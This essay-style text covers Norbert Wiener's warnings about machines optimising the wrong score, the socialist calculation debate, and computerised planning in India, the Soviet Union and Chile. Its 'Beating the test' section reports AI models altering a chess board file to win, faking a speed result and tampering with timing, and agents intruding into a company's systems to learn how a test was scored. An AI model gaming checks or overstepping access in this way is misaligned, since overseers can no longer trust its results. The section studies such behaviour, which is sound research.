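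Samuel's strongest point was that responsibility stays with people. If a machine's intentions are its programmer's, a government that loses its cities because of a bad scoring rule can't blame the computer. Wiener agreed, but worried that officials would blame it anyway. He wrote in *God and Golem* that people like to shift responsibility for a terrible decision onto chance, their superiors or a device that they don't fully understand but presume to be objective. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and some of the rifles in a firing squad hold blanks. He expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to find comfort in the same way. Samuel's argument takes this excuse away, which might make the people who write the rules more careful, but assigning blame after an attack wouldn't undo the damage.

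Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two years later he told Burck about only one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. He thought scientists were about as likely to build a reasonable copy of the brain as all Americans were to have heart attacks on the same night.

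In March 1981, Samuel (1981) sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on one of Wiener's older papers. He accused Wiener of developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. He much preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threatened humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which he considered still valid. But a war game that undercounts a country's own dead is a human mistake built into a machine, so by agreeing with that view Samuel accepted the premise he needed to reject. He was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but their success in offices is little evidence of what a learning machine would do with nuclear weapons.

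Other scientists were also impatient with Wiener. According to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, and they typically told him that Wiener was a great mathematician but an eccentric. Paul Armer of RAND, who surveyed attitudes toward intelligent machines in the early 1960s, wanted to make people more tolerant of research on them because he thought hostility was holding it back.

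The public was mostly hearing about rebellious machines, which didn't help. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) sees Wiener's article as the symbolic beginning of a new view of people and machines, and quotes a comic poem from 1961 by Felicia Lamport in which machines openly defy science and scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners". Samuel's reply answers that fear of rebellion very well.

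### Who would write the score?

The 1960 article warned that the rules of the war game might not match what the country wants. *God and Golem* gives reasons to expect the rules to understate the harm of atomic war. Wiener pointed out that there were no experts in atomic warfare, because nobody had lived through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so any estimate of the hunger, disease and demoralization that would follow was a guess. People who guessed low could present themselves as patriots, while people who guessed high were telling the army and navy that they had lost much of their purpose, and the missile companies that they would lose an ideal market. Wiener therefore expected many of the people involved to ask for the £200 and forget to ask that the son survive.

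In the invented example, someone has to decide whether the country's own losses count for half or for double, and the people with the most influence over that choice may have reasons to prefer half. Wiener offered no evidence that anyone had rigged a war game this way. He gave even less support for his claim that the superpowers were considering learning machines for the decision to launch, saying only that he knew of nothing to contradict it.

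Wiener was sceptical of the engineering remedy of the day, the failsafe device, which makes a machine break down harmlessly. A pump that fails by emptying itself is much safer than one that explodes. He thought such devices were useful and perhaps necessary, but effective only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. In the war game nothing breaks down, so a failsafe built to detect breakdowns would not operate.

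Wiener had more hope for machines that work alongside a human critic. In machine translation, for example, the computer would offer several versions of each sentence and an expert linguist would choose among them, which would also teach the machine what a good translation is. He wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines in the same way. This avoids having to write down a complete rule for success in advance, because the expert can recognise a good result without being able to define it. But Wiener noted that atomic warfare has no experts, so this remedy is least available in the case that worried him most.

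### Beating the test

Researchers have now seen machines satisfy a score while defeating its purpose. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI models were told to win at chess against a powerful chess program. Some of the models tried to win by altering the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. This is close to what Wiener predicted, but he expected a machine to sacrifice everything except victory according to the rules, and these models broke the rules of chess as well.

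*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) describes a model that was asked to make a piece of code run faster. It found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timing. In August 2026, METR, which published the work and tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported on AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a security test, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

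These cases are much stronger evidence for Wiener's claim about scoring than for his claim about national ruin, because they come from tests and people found out what had happened. They also don't show how often a scoring error would matter in practice, since researchers tend to write about the cases where it did.

They do count against one part of his explanation. Wiener blamed literal-mindedness, and a natural remedy is a machine that understands what people mean. But when the METR researchers asked a model whether its user had intended this kind of behaviour, it said no. Even if the father in Jacobs's story had explained to the monkey's paw that he wanted his son to live, it might have understood him and still delivered the £200.

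## Could a computer plan a whole economy?

Wiener assumed that a machine could do the calculations, and worried about how people scored the results. Since 1920 economists had been arguing about the more basic question of whether a government that owned every mine, farm and factory could work out what they should produce. This argument, called the socialist calculation debate, began long before electronic computers existed, and people later proposed computers as an answer. Soviet, Chilean and Indian officials tried versions of that answer, but the debate was mostly about what planners could do even with willing officials and excellent machines.

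### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods, and even use money to do it. If they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities would have to respect that rate when they handed out tobacco. But the state would own all production goods, such as ore and machine tools, so nobody would buy or sell them. Mises concluded that these goods would have no prices, and that planners couldn't work out what anything cost.

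Suppose engineers can build a footbridge with 5 tons of steel, or with 3 tons of steel and three extra weeks of labour. A private builder can compare the two using the price of steel and the wage. Mises argued that a central planner, who has only the quantities, could not tell which was cheaper, even if every worker was honest and did exactly what the plan said. He thought a farmer working alone could weigh grazing against hunting in his head, because he could see the whole process. In an industrial economy no single mind could do this, and planners would be "groping in the dark", a phrase Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) quote in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* to dispute it.

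### Lange's trial and error

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone described an efficient socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations, much like those for a market in which supply equals demand. He didn't think anyone could solve them in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find the solution by trial and error.

In Lange's scheme, people buy consumer goods freely, and a Central Planning Board sets prices for everything that factories use. Managers must choose the cheapest method at those prices and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If factories order 120 tons of steel at a price of 10 and the mills offer only 100 tons, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers the price. Lange suggested putting a statue of Mises in the hall of the planning ministry, in gratitude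 for his raising the problem.

By the late 1940s prominent economists thought Lange had won the argument, but Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, disagreed. According to the introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek had asked in 1940 what would stop Lange's managers from cheating, and how the board could check their calculations without a large number of controllers.

### Hayek's objections

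In the 1930s Hayek argued that planners would have too many equations to solve. He later put more weight on a different problem, arguing in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the information that goes into the equations is never "given" to a single mind. One person knows that a machine is half idle, and another has surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are sailing half empty. Such facts change from day to day, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in quality or location.

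Hayek thought prices got around this. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price of tin rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know why.

Later Austrian economists, notably Don Lavoie, regard this as the real argument. Cottrell and Cockshott report that Lavoie even chided Hayek for mentioning the number of equations, since the trouble was that nobody could write them down. Faster computers help with a large number of equations. Looking at an actual plan helps us see whether they also help with missing knowledge.

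### Balancing a plan

Input-output analysis, developed by the economist Wassily Leontief, starts from the fact that industries use each other's products. Take an invented economy with two sectors, fuel (sector 1) and metal (sector 2). Making a unit of fuel uses up 0.2 units of fuel and 0.4 of metal. Making a unit of metal uses up 0.3 units of fuel and 0.1 of metal. Households and other final users want 60 units of fuel and 30 of metal. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the total amounts to produce, then

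*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 60

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 30

The answer is 105 units of fuel and 80 of metal. To check it, add up what production uses:

- Fuel: 0.2 × 105 + 0.3 × 80 = 21 + 24 = 45, which leaves 60.
- Metal: 0.4 × 105 + 0.1 × 80 = 42 + 8 = 50, which leaves 30.

Economists write this for any number of goods as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *A* is the table of input requirements and *d* is final demand. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, gives the conditions for this equation to have a usable answer. Roughly, the economy must be able to make more than it uses up. If a unit of fuel took 1.1 units of fuel to make, no plan could supply any fuel for final demand.

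Planners can also reach the answer in rounds. They start with final demand, 60 and 30, work out the inputs needed to produce those amounts, and add them to final demand, which gives 81 and 57. Then they work out the inputs for these new totals and add them to the original 60 and 30, which gives 93.3 and 68.1. The next round gives 99.1 and 74.1. The error roughly halves each time, and after ten rounds both figures are within 0.05 of the answer.

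### Prices without a market

In the fuel and metal example, each product has only one recipe, so planners have nothing to choose. *Linear programming* finds the best plan when planners have choices and limited resources. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich and the American mathematician George Dantzig developed it independently.

Suppose planners have 100 tons of steel and 70 weeks of labour. A tractor takes 2 tons and one week, and a stove takes 1 ton and one week. The planners value a tractor at 5 points and a stove at 3. If they make only tractors, the steel runs out after 50, and the plan scores 250. If they make only stoves, the labour runs out after 70, and the plan scores 210. The best plan is 30 tractors and 40 stoves, which uses all the steel and labour and scores 270.

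The same calculation produces a price for each resource, which economists call a *shadow price*. With one more ton of steel, the best plan is 31 tractors and 39 stoves, which scores 272, so a ton of steel is worth 2 points. One more week of labour is worth 1 point. For the footbridge, five tons of steel are worth 10 points, while three tons and three weeks of labour are worth 9, so the planners should use more labour and less steel.

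Kantorovich's method gives steel a price even though nobody in this economy has ever sold any, so Mises was wrong if he meant that only a market can give production goods usable prices. Hayek had already conceded something like this in 1945, when he wrote that even a single mind with all the facts would need to attach such a number to each scarce resource. But a planner using the method needs to know how much steel there is, what each product requires and how much each product is worth, and Hayek argued that no planner has that information.

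### How long would the sums take?

A complete input-output table for *N* goods has *N*² entries. Solving the equations by elimination, the textbook method, takes roughly *N*³ steps, so doubling the number of goods means eight times the work. Going through the table in rounds instead takes about *N*² steps per round. But most of the entries are zero, because most goods are not used to make any given product. If the computer stores only the inputs each product uses, in what is called a sparse table, each round takes about *N* × *M* steps, where *M* is the average number of inputs per product.

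The times below are rough calculations for a machine that does two billion steps a second, about the peak speed of the Cray-2. They assume ten rounds and 100 inputs per product.

| Goods | Elimination, full table | Ten rounds, full table | Ten rounds, sparse table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 seconds | 0.005 seconds | 0.0005 seconds |
| 100,000 | 6 days | 50 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 million | 16 years | 1.4 hours | 0.5 seconds |
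| 12 million | 27,000 years | 8 days | 6 seconds |

The last row uses the economist Alec Nove's estimate of the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy. In his foreword to Mises, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko joking that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to work out every detail of the following year's plan. That figure is about right for the slowest method in the table, though probably by coincidence, and far too high for the fastest.

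Memory was a tighter limit than speed. Even the sparse table for 12 million goods would have more than a billion entries, too many to fit in the Cray-2's two gigabytes. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Cockshott estimated that the full table would need 10¹⁵ bytes of memory, costing more than $100 billion. At the price he quotes, $1,000 per million bytes, it would have cost $1 trillion. He thought a computer that could hold the sparse version would cost a few million dollars.

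In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) tested the sparse method on a cheap computer from 2004, which balanced a plan for a million products with 60 inputs each in 68 seconds. They estimated that 10 million products with 2,000 inputs each would take about an hour on a machine with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their result refutes the claim that planners could never balance so many equations.

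Balancing a plan is easier than choosing the best one, though. To choose the best plan, Cockshott had proposed a program that starts with a random allocation of stocks among industries, then keeps moving resources from the best-supplied industries to the worst-supplied, counting shortages much more heavily than surpluses. In tests it got stuck with resources left unused, so he added random disturbances to get it moving again. He tested it on randomly generated economies, and claimed only that it came close to the best plan.

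The equations Barone and Lange had in mind, in which every consumer and firm responds to every price, are harder still. Cockshott and Cottrell cite a 2006 proof that finding this sort of equilibrium belongs to a class of problems whose difficulty can grow explosively with size. They point out that a market of *n* people has the same trouble, because its computing power grows only in proportion to *n*. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks markets find the perfect answer, but Hayek didn't think that. He wrote that people's adjustments to prices are probably never perfect, and that it was enough of a marvel that they move in the right direction.

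### Lange's computer

In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his old essay, his answer to Hayek would be "so what's the trouble?" Planners could put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a sort of slow, pre-electronic computer. It works by feedback, he argued, with delays and swings that people experience as business cycles, and it may never settle. Each price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, while a computer can try millions of wrong prices without hurting anyone.

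"Less than a second" was true only for a very coarse plan. The DEC machine of 1966, which did 250,000 additions a second, could have solved a plan for about 60 goods by elimination in that time. A machine ten times as fast could have handled about 135. Planners could reduce an economy to 60 sectors only by treating broad categories, such as all machinery, as single products.

Lange admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, or would need one that cost too much, and that planners should leave these to the market. Because socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops, he saw no use in replacing them. He wanted actual sales to confirm the computer's forecasts. Since its forecasts would need this confirmation, the computer would count as recommending rather than deciding on the scale of delegation.

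Lange wanted computers to do more in long-term investment, where he thought markets did worst, because current prices reflect current conditions and investment changes those conditions. He gave the example of television, where the industry created the demand for sets. He proposed choosing an objective, such as the largest increase in national income over some period, and calculating future shadow prices from it. But before the television industry existed, a planner would have had no record of what was needed to make a set or how many people wanted one. Lange accepted that major investments would rest on political judgment, and said very little about where the figures for the calculation would come from.

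### What speed can't supply

In the fuel and metal economy, the planner presumably gets the figure of 0.3 units of fuel per unit of metal from the metalworks. Suppose the furnaces have aged and the true figure is now 0.36. A planner still using 0.3 would order 105 units of fuel and 80 of metal, however fast its computer was. The metalworks would then burn 28.8 units of fuel instead of 24, leaving final users with 55.2 units instead of 60.

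Measuring more often helps, as it did for the treasury program that kept correcting its spending. But the people who report the figures know how the planner will use them. A manager whose furnaces are fine might still report 0.36 to keep 4.8 units of fuel in reserve, and the planner can't tell from the number whether anything is wrong with the furnaces.

Averages can mislead a planner even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose that 0.3 units of fuel per unit of metal is the average of two works of equal size, one using 0.2 and the other 0.4. The planner cuts metal production by 20 units and expects to save 6 units of fuel, but the saving is 4 if the cut falls on the efficient works and 8 if it falls on the wasteful one. This is what Hayek meant when he said that statistics lump together things whose differences matter. A planner with a modern computer could easily list the two works separately,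 but then somebody would have to report on each of them, and on each furnace if the furnaces differ.

Cockshott and Cottrell think Hayek was out of date. They note that nobody knows all the parts that go into an Airbus A340, and that the list is kept in a database. Hayek's shipper knew about empty ships, and airlines put similar knowledge about empty seats into computerised booking systems decades ago. They also argue that Hayek's tin users need to know more than the price. If tin is expensive because of a strike, the users should wait, but if the mines are running out, they should redesign their products.

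Cockshott and Cottrell are right about tin, and the booking systems show that people can centralise some of the knowledge Hayek thought too local to collect. But a booking system records which seats are empty on flights an airline has already decided to run, and the A340's parts list leaves out what a foreman would do if a part didn't arrive. Cockshott and Cottrell concede in a footnote that a firm's records show only that a favourable combination of inputs and outputs is possible, not how to achieve it.

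Cockshott and Cottrell's own plan measures cost in labour time. In their example, a ton of iron takes 20 days of direct labour, or about 39 days including the labour needed to produce the coal and iron used to make it. Mises had rejected this unit, arguing that it ignores the cost of using up natural resources and treats everyone's labour as alike. The tractor example supports him on resources, since steel had a shadow price because its supply was limited, however little labour went into it. Like Lange, Cockshott and Cottrell would keep a market for consumer goods to find out what consumers want.

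Austrian economists reply that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until people compete to find it. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that no advance in computing can replace this process of discovery. In the tractor example, the program can compare only the two products in its table. A private firm that thinks people would prefer a new kind of heater can make a few, and it loses its own money if it is wrong. A planning agency could also pay for experiments, as governments often do, but somebody has to decide which ones to try and when to stop, and linear programming doesn't help with those decisions. Some supporters of planning take the knowledge problem seriously. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) treats the computing objection as settled but calls the problem of knowing what to produce "still very valid".

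### Does AI change the answer?

AI could help with Hayek's harder objection because it can learn from records that nobody would have typed into an input-output table. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful version of this case in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about the neighbourhood, the model implies, as Hayek argued, that she should control the café. If AI can extract that knowledge from sales data and transcripts, headquarters can own it too, and the benefits of coordination begin to favour central control.

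They also give a condition for central control to be better once knowledge can move. Let *N* be the number of managers and *K* the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. Let α be the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could get without headquarters, and λ the number of times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. Central control is better if

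λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2, both invented numbers. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination must make effort about six times as valuable for the formula to show that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. The formula gives only a sufficient condition, so central control may be better at lower values too.

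Advocates of computer planning cite companies as evidence. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office used a satellite network to decide what every store should stock. These cases show that a central office with good data can make decisions that local staff used to make. But Mrs. Fields bought its flour at market prices, and its customers could go elsewhere if they disliked the cookies. A planner for the whole economy would have neither market prices nor competitors to reveal its mistakes.

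Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could move the other way. Headquarters holds much of a franchise's know-how, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI might give that know-how to a café owner, who would then no longer need the chain. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI handles rare situations and unusual preferences badly, but expect those gaps to shrink. Karadimas (2023) thinks a notable part of local knowledge will stay out of reach of even the most advanced AI. Neither side has tested its prediction on anything like a national economy.

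Fernández Salguero's simulation compares a planner with a market in invented economies of 150 sectors, and the planner does much better. Its average loss, a combined score for problems such as shortages and inequality, is 0.10 in the main runs, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But the planner has the input-output table and the market's firms don't. In a typical run, about 41 percent of sectors have no firm at all, so the market is bound to leave people short. The program also fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero. Fernández Salguero points all this out and says the result doesn't show that planning works better in reality.

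### Who sets the weights?

Even with perfect information, somebody has to decide that a tractor is worth 5 points and a stove 3. Suppose the ministry values a tractor at 2 instead, with the same factories, workers and stock of steel. The best plan is now 70 stoves and no tractors. This leaves 30 tons of steel unused, so the shadow price of steel falls from 2 to zero, and every decision that uses the price changes with it.

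Most of the case for feasibility leaves this choice out. Cockshott assumes that the authorities start with a list of target outputs, and says he isn't concerned with how they arrive at it. Mises leaves the same gap when he talks of getting the most satisfaction out of given resources. Cottrell and Cockshott ask whose satisfaction this is and who defines it. They call constructing a single measure of social welfare "a notoriously difficult if not chimerical task".

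Lange's consumer market is a partial answer, because people show how much they want stoves by buying them. It gives more weight to people with more money, which is one reason he wanted incomes to be more equal. It also can't show how much people want a cleaner river or a larger army, or how much they would give up now for their grandchildren. In Lange's scheme, the board decides on public goods and the rate of investment.

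Planners could publish their weights and ask a parliament to vote on them. This would work if the economy produced only tractors and stoves, but with 12 million products, members could vote only on broad categories. The officials who divided those categories into products would then make most of the choices.

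## What happened when governments planned with computers?

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the governments of India, the Soviet Union and Chile tried to use computers to help with planning. None came close to letting a computer set a plan. Indian planners struggled to get a computer. Soviet ministries bought many computers but wouldn't connect them, and Chile had little more than a mainframe and some telex machines when a military coup ended its experiment. These cases therefore can't settle whether Lange or Hayek was right. They are better evidence of how officials react to proposals to automate part of their work.

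### India's "fancy calculating machine"

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis was convinced that India's economic planning depended on computers. *'Fancy Calculating Machine'* (Menon, 2017) recounts how he and the Indian Statistical Institute campaigned after independence in 1947 to bring the country its first ones. He first sought help from the US government. An extract from Menon's book in ThePrint describes a proposal from the American aid office in Delhi, which asked Washington for $1 million for a computer and $500,000 for two to three years of training. The US government refused, as it had before. In the summer of 1957 the American ambassador explained that John Hollister, the head of the aid agency, thought he couldn't justify spending a million dollars on "a fancy calculating machine" when India had so much unemployment.

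Hollister's argument is weaker than it sounds. If the planners were directing $10 billion of investment (an invented figure), a computer that improved the results by only 0.015 percent would have repaid the whole $1.5 million. A better objection is that the planners may have been held back by missing data rather than by arithmetic, since a computer can't work out where people need jobs unless somebody has counted those people.

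The institute did acquire computers in the years after independence. Another extract, in Outlook India, calls Mahalanobis a "silent partisan" of Lange's view that computers had answered Hayek. But Mahalanobis wanted the machines to serve the people who drew up the five-year plans. This is the lowest level of delegation, where the machine supplies information. Hollister objected to the price and didn't suggest that the computer would take decisions away from anybody.

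### Kitov's network

Soviet planners had more ambitious ideas, and *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces several of them through "the maze of Party and government agencies". The first came from Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer who read Wiener's book in a secret military library in 1951, when Soviet ideologists were denouncing cybernetics as a pseudo-science. From 1954 he ran the country's first computer centre, for the Ministry of Defence. According to Kitov and Kitova (his son and the daughter of his later collaborator Viktor Glushkov), by 1958 he had outlined a state network of computing centres that would automate administrative work across the country.

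In 1959 Kitov proposed a "unified automated management system" linking computers at large factories and government agencies. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, never supported it. Military officials worried that they would have to share information with civilian planners. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its internet in the 1960s* reports that Kitov lost his job and his party membership for criticising the Ministry of Defence.

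In October 1961, in time for a Communist Party congress, Soviet scientists published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in which Kitov again called for a single automated system to control the national economy. The new party programme promised wide use of computers in planning and management, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

### Alarm in Washington

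American intelligence analysts took Soviet cybernetics seriously. Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how John Ford, who led a CIA task force on the subject, briefed senior officials at Robert McNamara's house on 15 October 1962. News that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba interrupted his talk.

Five days later, in the middle of the missile crisis, President Kennedy's assistant Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote to warn Attorney General Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 they might have whole groups of industries under feedback control by "self-teaching computers". If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". Five years earlier, Hollister had thought that a computer would be a waste of money for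 a country with economic problems.

Schlesinger's forecast was badly wrong. In 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet officials had chosen a site in Moscow for the centre of a national economic information system, and that architects and engineers were drawing up technical plans for it. But the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to develop the system, had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first one in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine, and installed it in a local high school. The CIA also counted 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a network, but few had more than one machine and nobody had linked them. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968.

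The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts that was much less impressed. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning did no more than American corporations already did collectively. He said that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the enormous amount of data the Soviets were collecting, and that computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". Herbert Simon, who was also involved, recalled that the panel called the CIA's document a "fairy story", although a frightening report would have paid for American AI research for years. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

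The analysts had mistaken the hopes of Soviet cyberneticians for what their government was doing. A CIA report on Soviet AI research sensibly called the field "far out", but it also predicted that a machine able to improve economic or strategic planning would greatly help a "relatively monolithic" system like the Soviet one. The next attempt to build a network showed that the Soviet system was much less monolithic than the report assumed.

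### Glushkov's bigger plan

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a three-tier computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It would have one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at factories and other economically important places. The network would use existing telephone lines, and any terminal could contact any other. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would help the Soviet Union do without money.

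He mainly argued that paperwork had become unmanageable. He estimated that without change, the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980, which means doubling about every three and a half years. He expected OGAS to cost at least 100 billion rubles and to return five times the investment in its first fifteen years.

A rough calculation suggests that the network was big enough to handle at least the data entry. A sparse input-output table for 12 million products would have had about 1.2 billion entries, or 60,000 for each of the 20,000 terminals. A clerk typing one entry every ten seconds would have needed 167 hours, or about four weeks of work, to enter them. Updating the table once a year would therefore have been easy, but weekly updates would have kept every terminal busy day and night.

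In CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the historian Benjamin Peters explains that state plans, rather than market prices, would still have determined economic decisions under OGAS. Computer models would have sped up those decisions by predicting where supply and demand would balance. Formally, the computers would only have made recommendations, but no official could have checked recommendations for millions of products, so OGAS would probably have drifted toward acting automatically, as a thermostat does.

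### The meeting of 1 October 1970

The launch of the American research network ARPANET in 1969 gave Glushkov his opportunity. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, Soviet leaders had heard about the American programme and were happy to receive proposals. On 1 October 1970 he presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in Stalin's former office. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) quotes the scene from Peters's book. Glushkov warned the Politburo that if it didn't build the full system now, economic difficulties would force it to return to the question in the second half of the 1970s.

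The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to back Glushkov, according to New East Digital Archive. But neither man attended the meeting, according to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*, and Glushkov didn't get the money. Peters writes that the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project, which is probably more accurate than the many accounts that treat the outcome as a rejection. In 1971 the next party congress endorsed only local information systems.

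The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was one powerful opponent of OGAS, because it would have come under the Central Statistical Administration and he saw that as a threat to his own ministry. *The Soviet Internet that never was* instead names the Central Statistical Administration itself and the State Planning Committee as opponents, both afraid of losing influence. These accounts can both be true. The statisticians might have liked to run a national network but disliked Glushkov's version, and Garbuzov could object to any version that made the statisticians more important.

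Some liberal economists feared that OGAS would give the centre too much control, which was almost the opposite of Garbuzov's fear that it would take power from his part of the centre. If a factory manager's stock of steel appeared on a screen in Moscow every morning, officials there could give daily orders about it, and the manager would lose what little freedom he had. Both Garbuzov and the liberals assumed that the computers would work. The liberals' fear was close to Dubarle's worry that a governing machine would make the state too good at getting its way.

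### What the ministries built

In the 1970s the Soviet government put a huge effort into computers for production control and planning, but it left the existing ministries in charge. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms. Each built its own information system, incompatible with the others.

When ministries keep records in incompatible ways, planners lose the figures they need most. If the fuel ministry records coal by mine and the metal ministry records it by grade, nobody can work out how much fuel goes into a unit of metal, though each ministry's system may be good on its own. The planner knows most about what happens inside each industry and least about how the industries fit together, even though coordinating them is the reason for having a national plan.

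Paperwork also increased. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. These probably weren't careful counts, since 3,000 a year is about eight a day for each person. He also reports that a factory manager had to collect more than 60 signatures to get permission to produce an ordinary flat iron. Lower officials adjusted their reports to look good, so the new systems collected inaccurate figures faster.

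Some of this planning was useful. Gilbey (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book, mentions that some local centres and industries gained quickly from linear programming. Kitov and Glushkov built a management system for the Ministry of Radio Industry, which Kitov and Kitova describe as the model for nine defence ministries. Each of these successes was within a single organisation, where the people who supplied the figures and the people who used them had the same boss. Even there, the computers only provided information or recommendations.

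### Too rigid or too chaotic?

Gerovitch and Peters agree that Soviet institutions stopped the network, but disagree about what was wrong with them. Gerovitch emphasises hierarchy, arguing that computerised decisions threatened officials' power, so the officials reviewed and reorganised the reform until it stopped. The cyberneticians had little defence, because they hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

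Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting and unregulated competition between institutions. He argues in his book that the Soviet administration suffered from too much flexibility rather than too little. His best-known point is the comparison with ARPANET, which he credits in *How Not to Network a Nation* to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration.

If Peters is right, a strong administrator with a protected budget could perhaps have built OGAS. If Gerovitch is right, a stronger leadership would have used the computers to strengthen its own position, as the ministries did. The 1970 meeting fits Peters's account better, since a monolithic state would have either approved the project or rejected it, but what the ministries built afterwards fits Gerovitch's.

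Peters and Gerovitch also differ about technology. Peters sets aside technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks, while Gerovitch describes an acute shortage of computers. Soviet engineers could build networks, but civilian economists still faced a real shortage, partly because of rivalry with the military. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open its network to civilian use. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while they were getting nothing, and that "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

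ARPANET is also a rather unfair comparison. As Gerovitch points out, it began with the modest goal of letting research groups share computers. A professor who joined didn't have to give up authority over anything. Under OGAS, every ministry would have had to reveal its resources and accept someone else's calculation of how to use them.

### Cybersyn

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in Chile's new Socialist government, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Flores had read Beer's work and could now try it on a national scale. The result was Project Cybersyn, whose history Medina (2011) tells in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The project needed the support of the president, Salvador Allende. Medina's *Designing freedom, regulating a nation* describes how Beer and a small Chilean team worked frantically for ten days to have a plan ready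 for the meeting with him.

The plan covered only the industries that the state was taking over. According to Medina, the team designed models of the nationalised factories and built a network to carry economic data quickly. The network used telex machines, which are typewriters that send text to each other over a line, so factories across a country 2,700 miles long could report to the capital without having their own computers. A single IBM mainframe processed the figures, and a Burroughs computer later took over some of the work.

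The best-known part of Cybersyn is the room where managers were to make critical decisions. A New York Times report, which the Mises Institute's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* quotes at length, describes a prototype with seven contoured chairs that had controls in their armrests. Managers were to sit in them and look at reports on projection screens. At least by design, Cybersyn gave managers information and left the decisions to them.

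But somebody has to choose what appears on the screens, and a busy network can overwhelm seven managers with figures, just as paperwork overwhelmed planners in Moscow. One remedy is to report only exceptions. Suppose a cement works produces 500 tons on a typical day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much a figure varies) of 20 tons. A program can ignore a day of 490 tons as ordinary variation and flag a day of 430. It can also alert the works first, and the ministry only if the problem is still there three days later, which gives local managers time to fix it.

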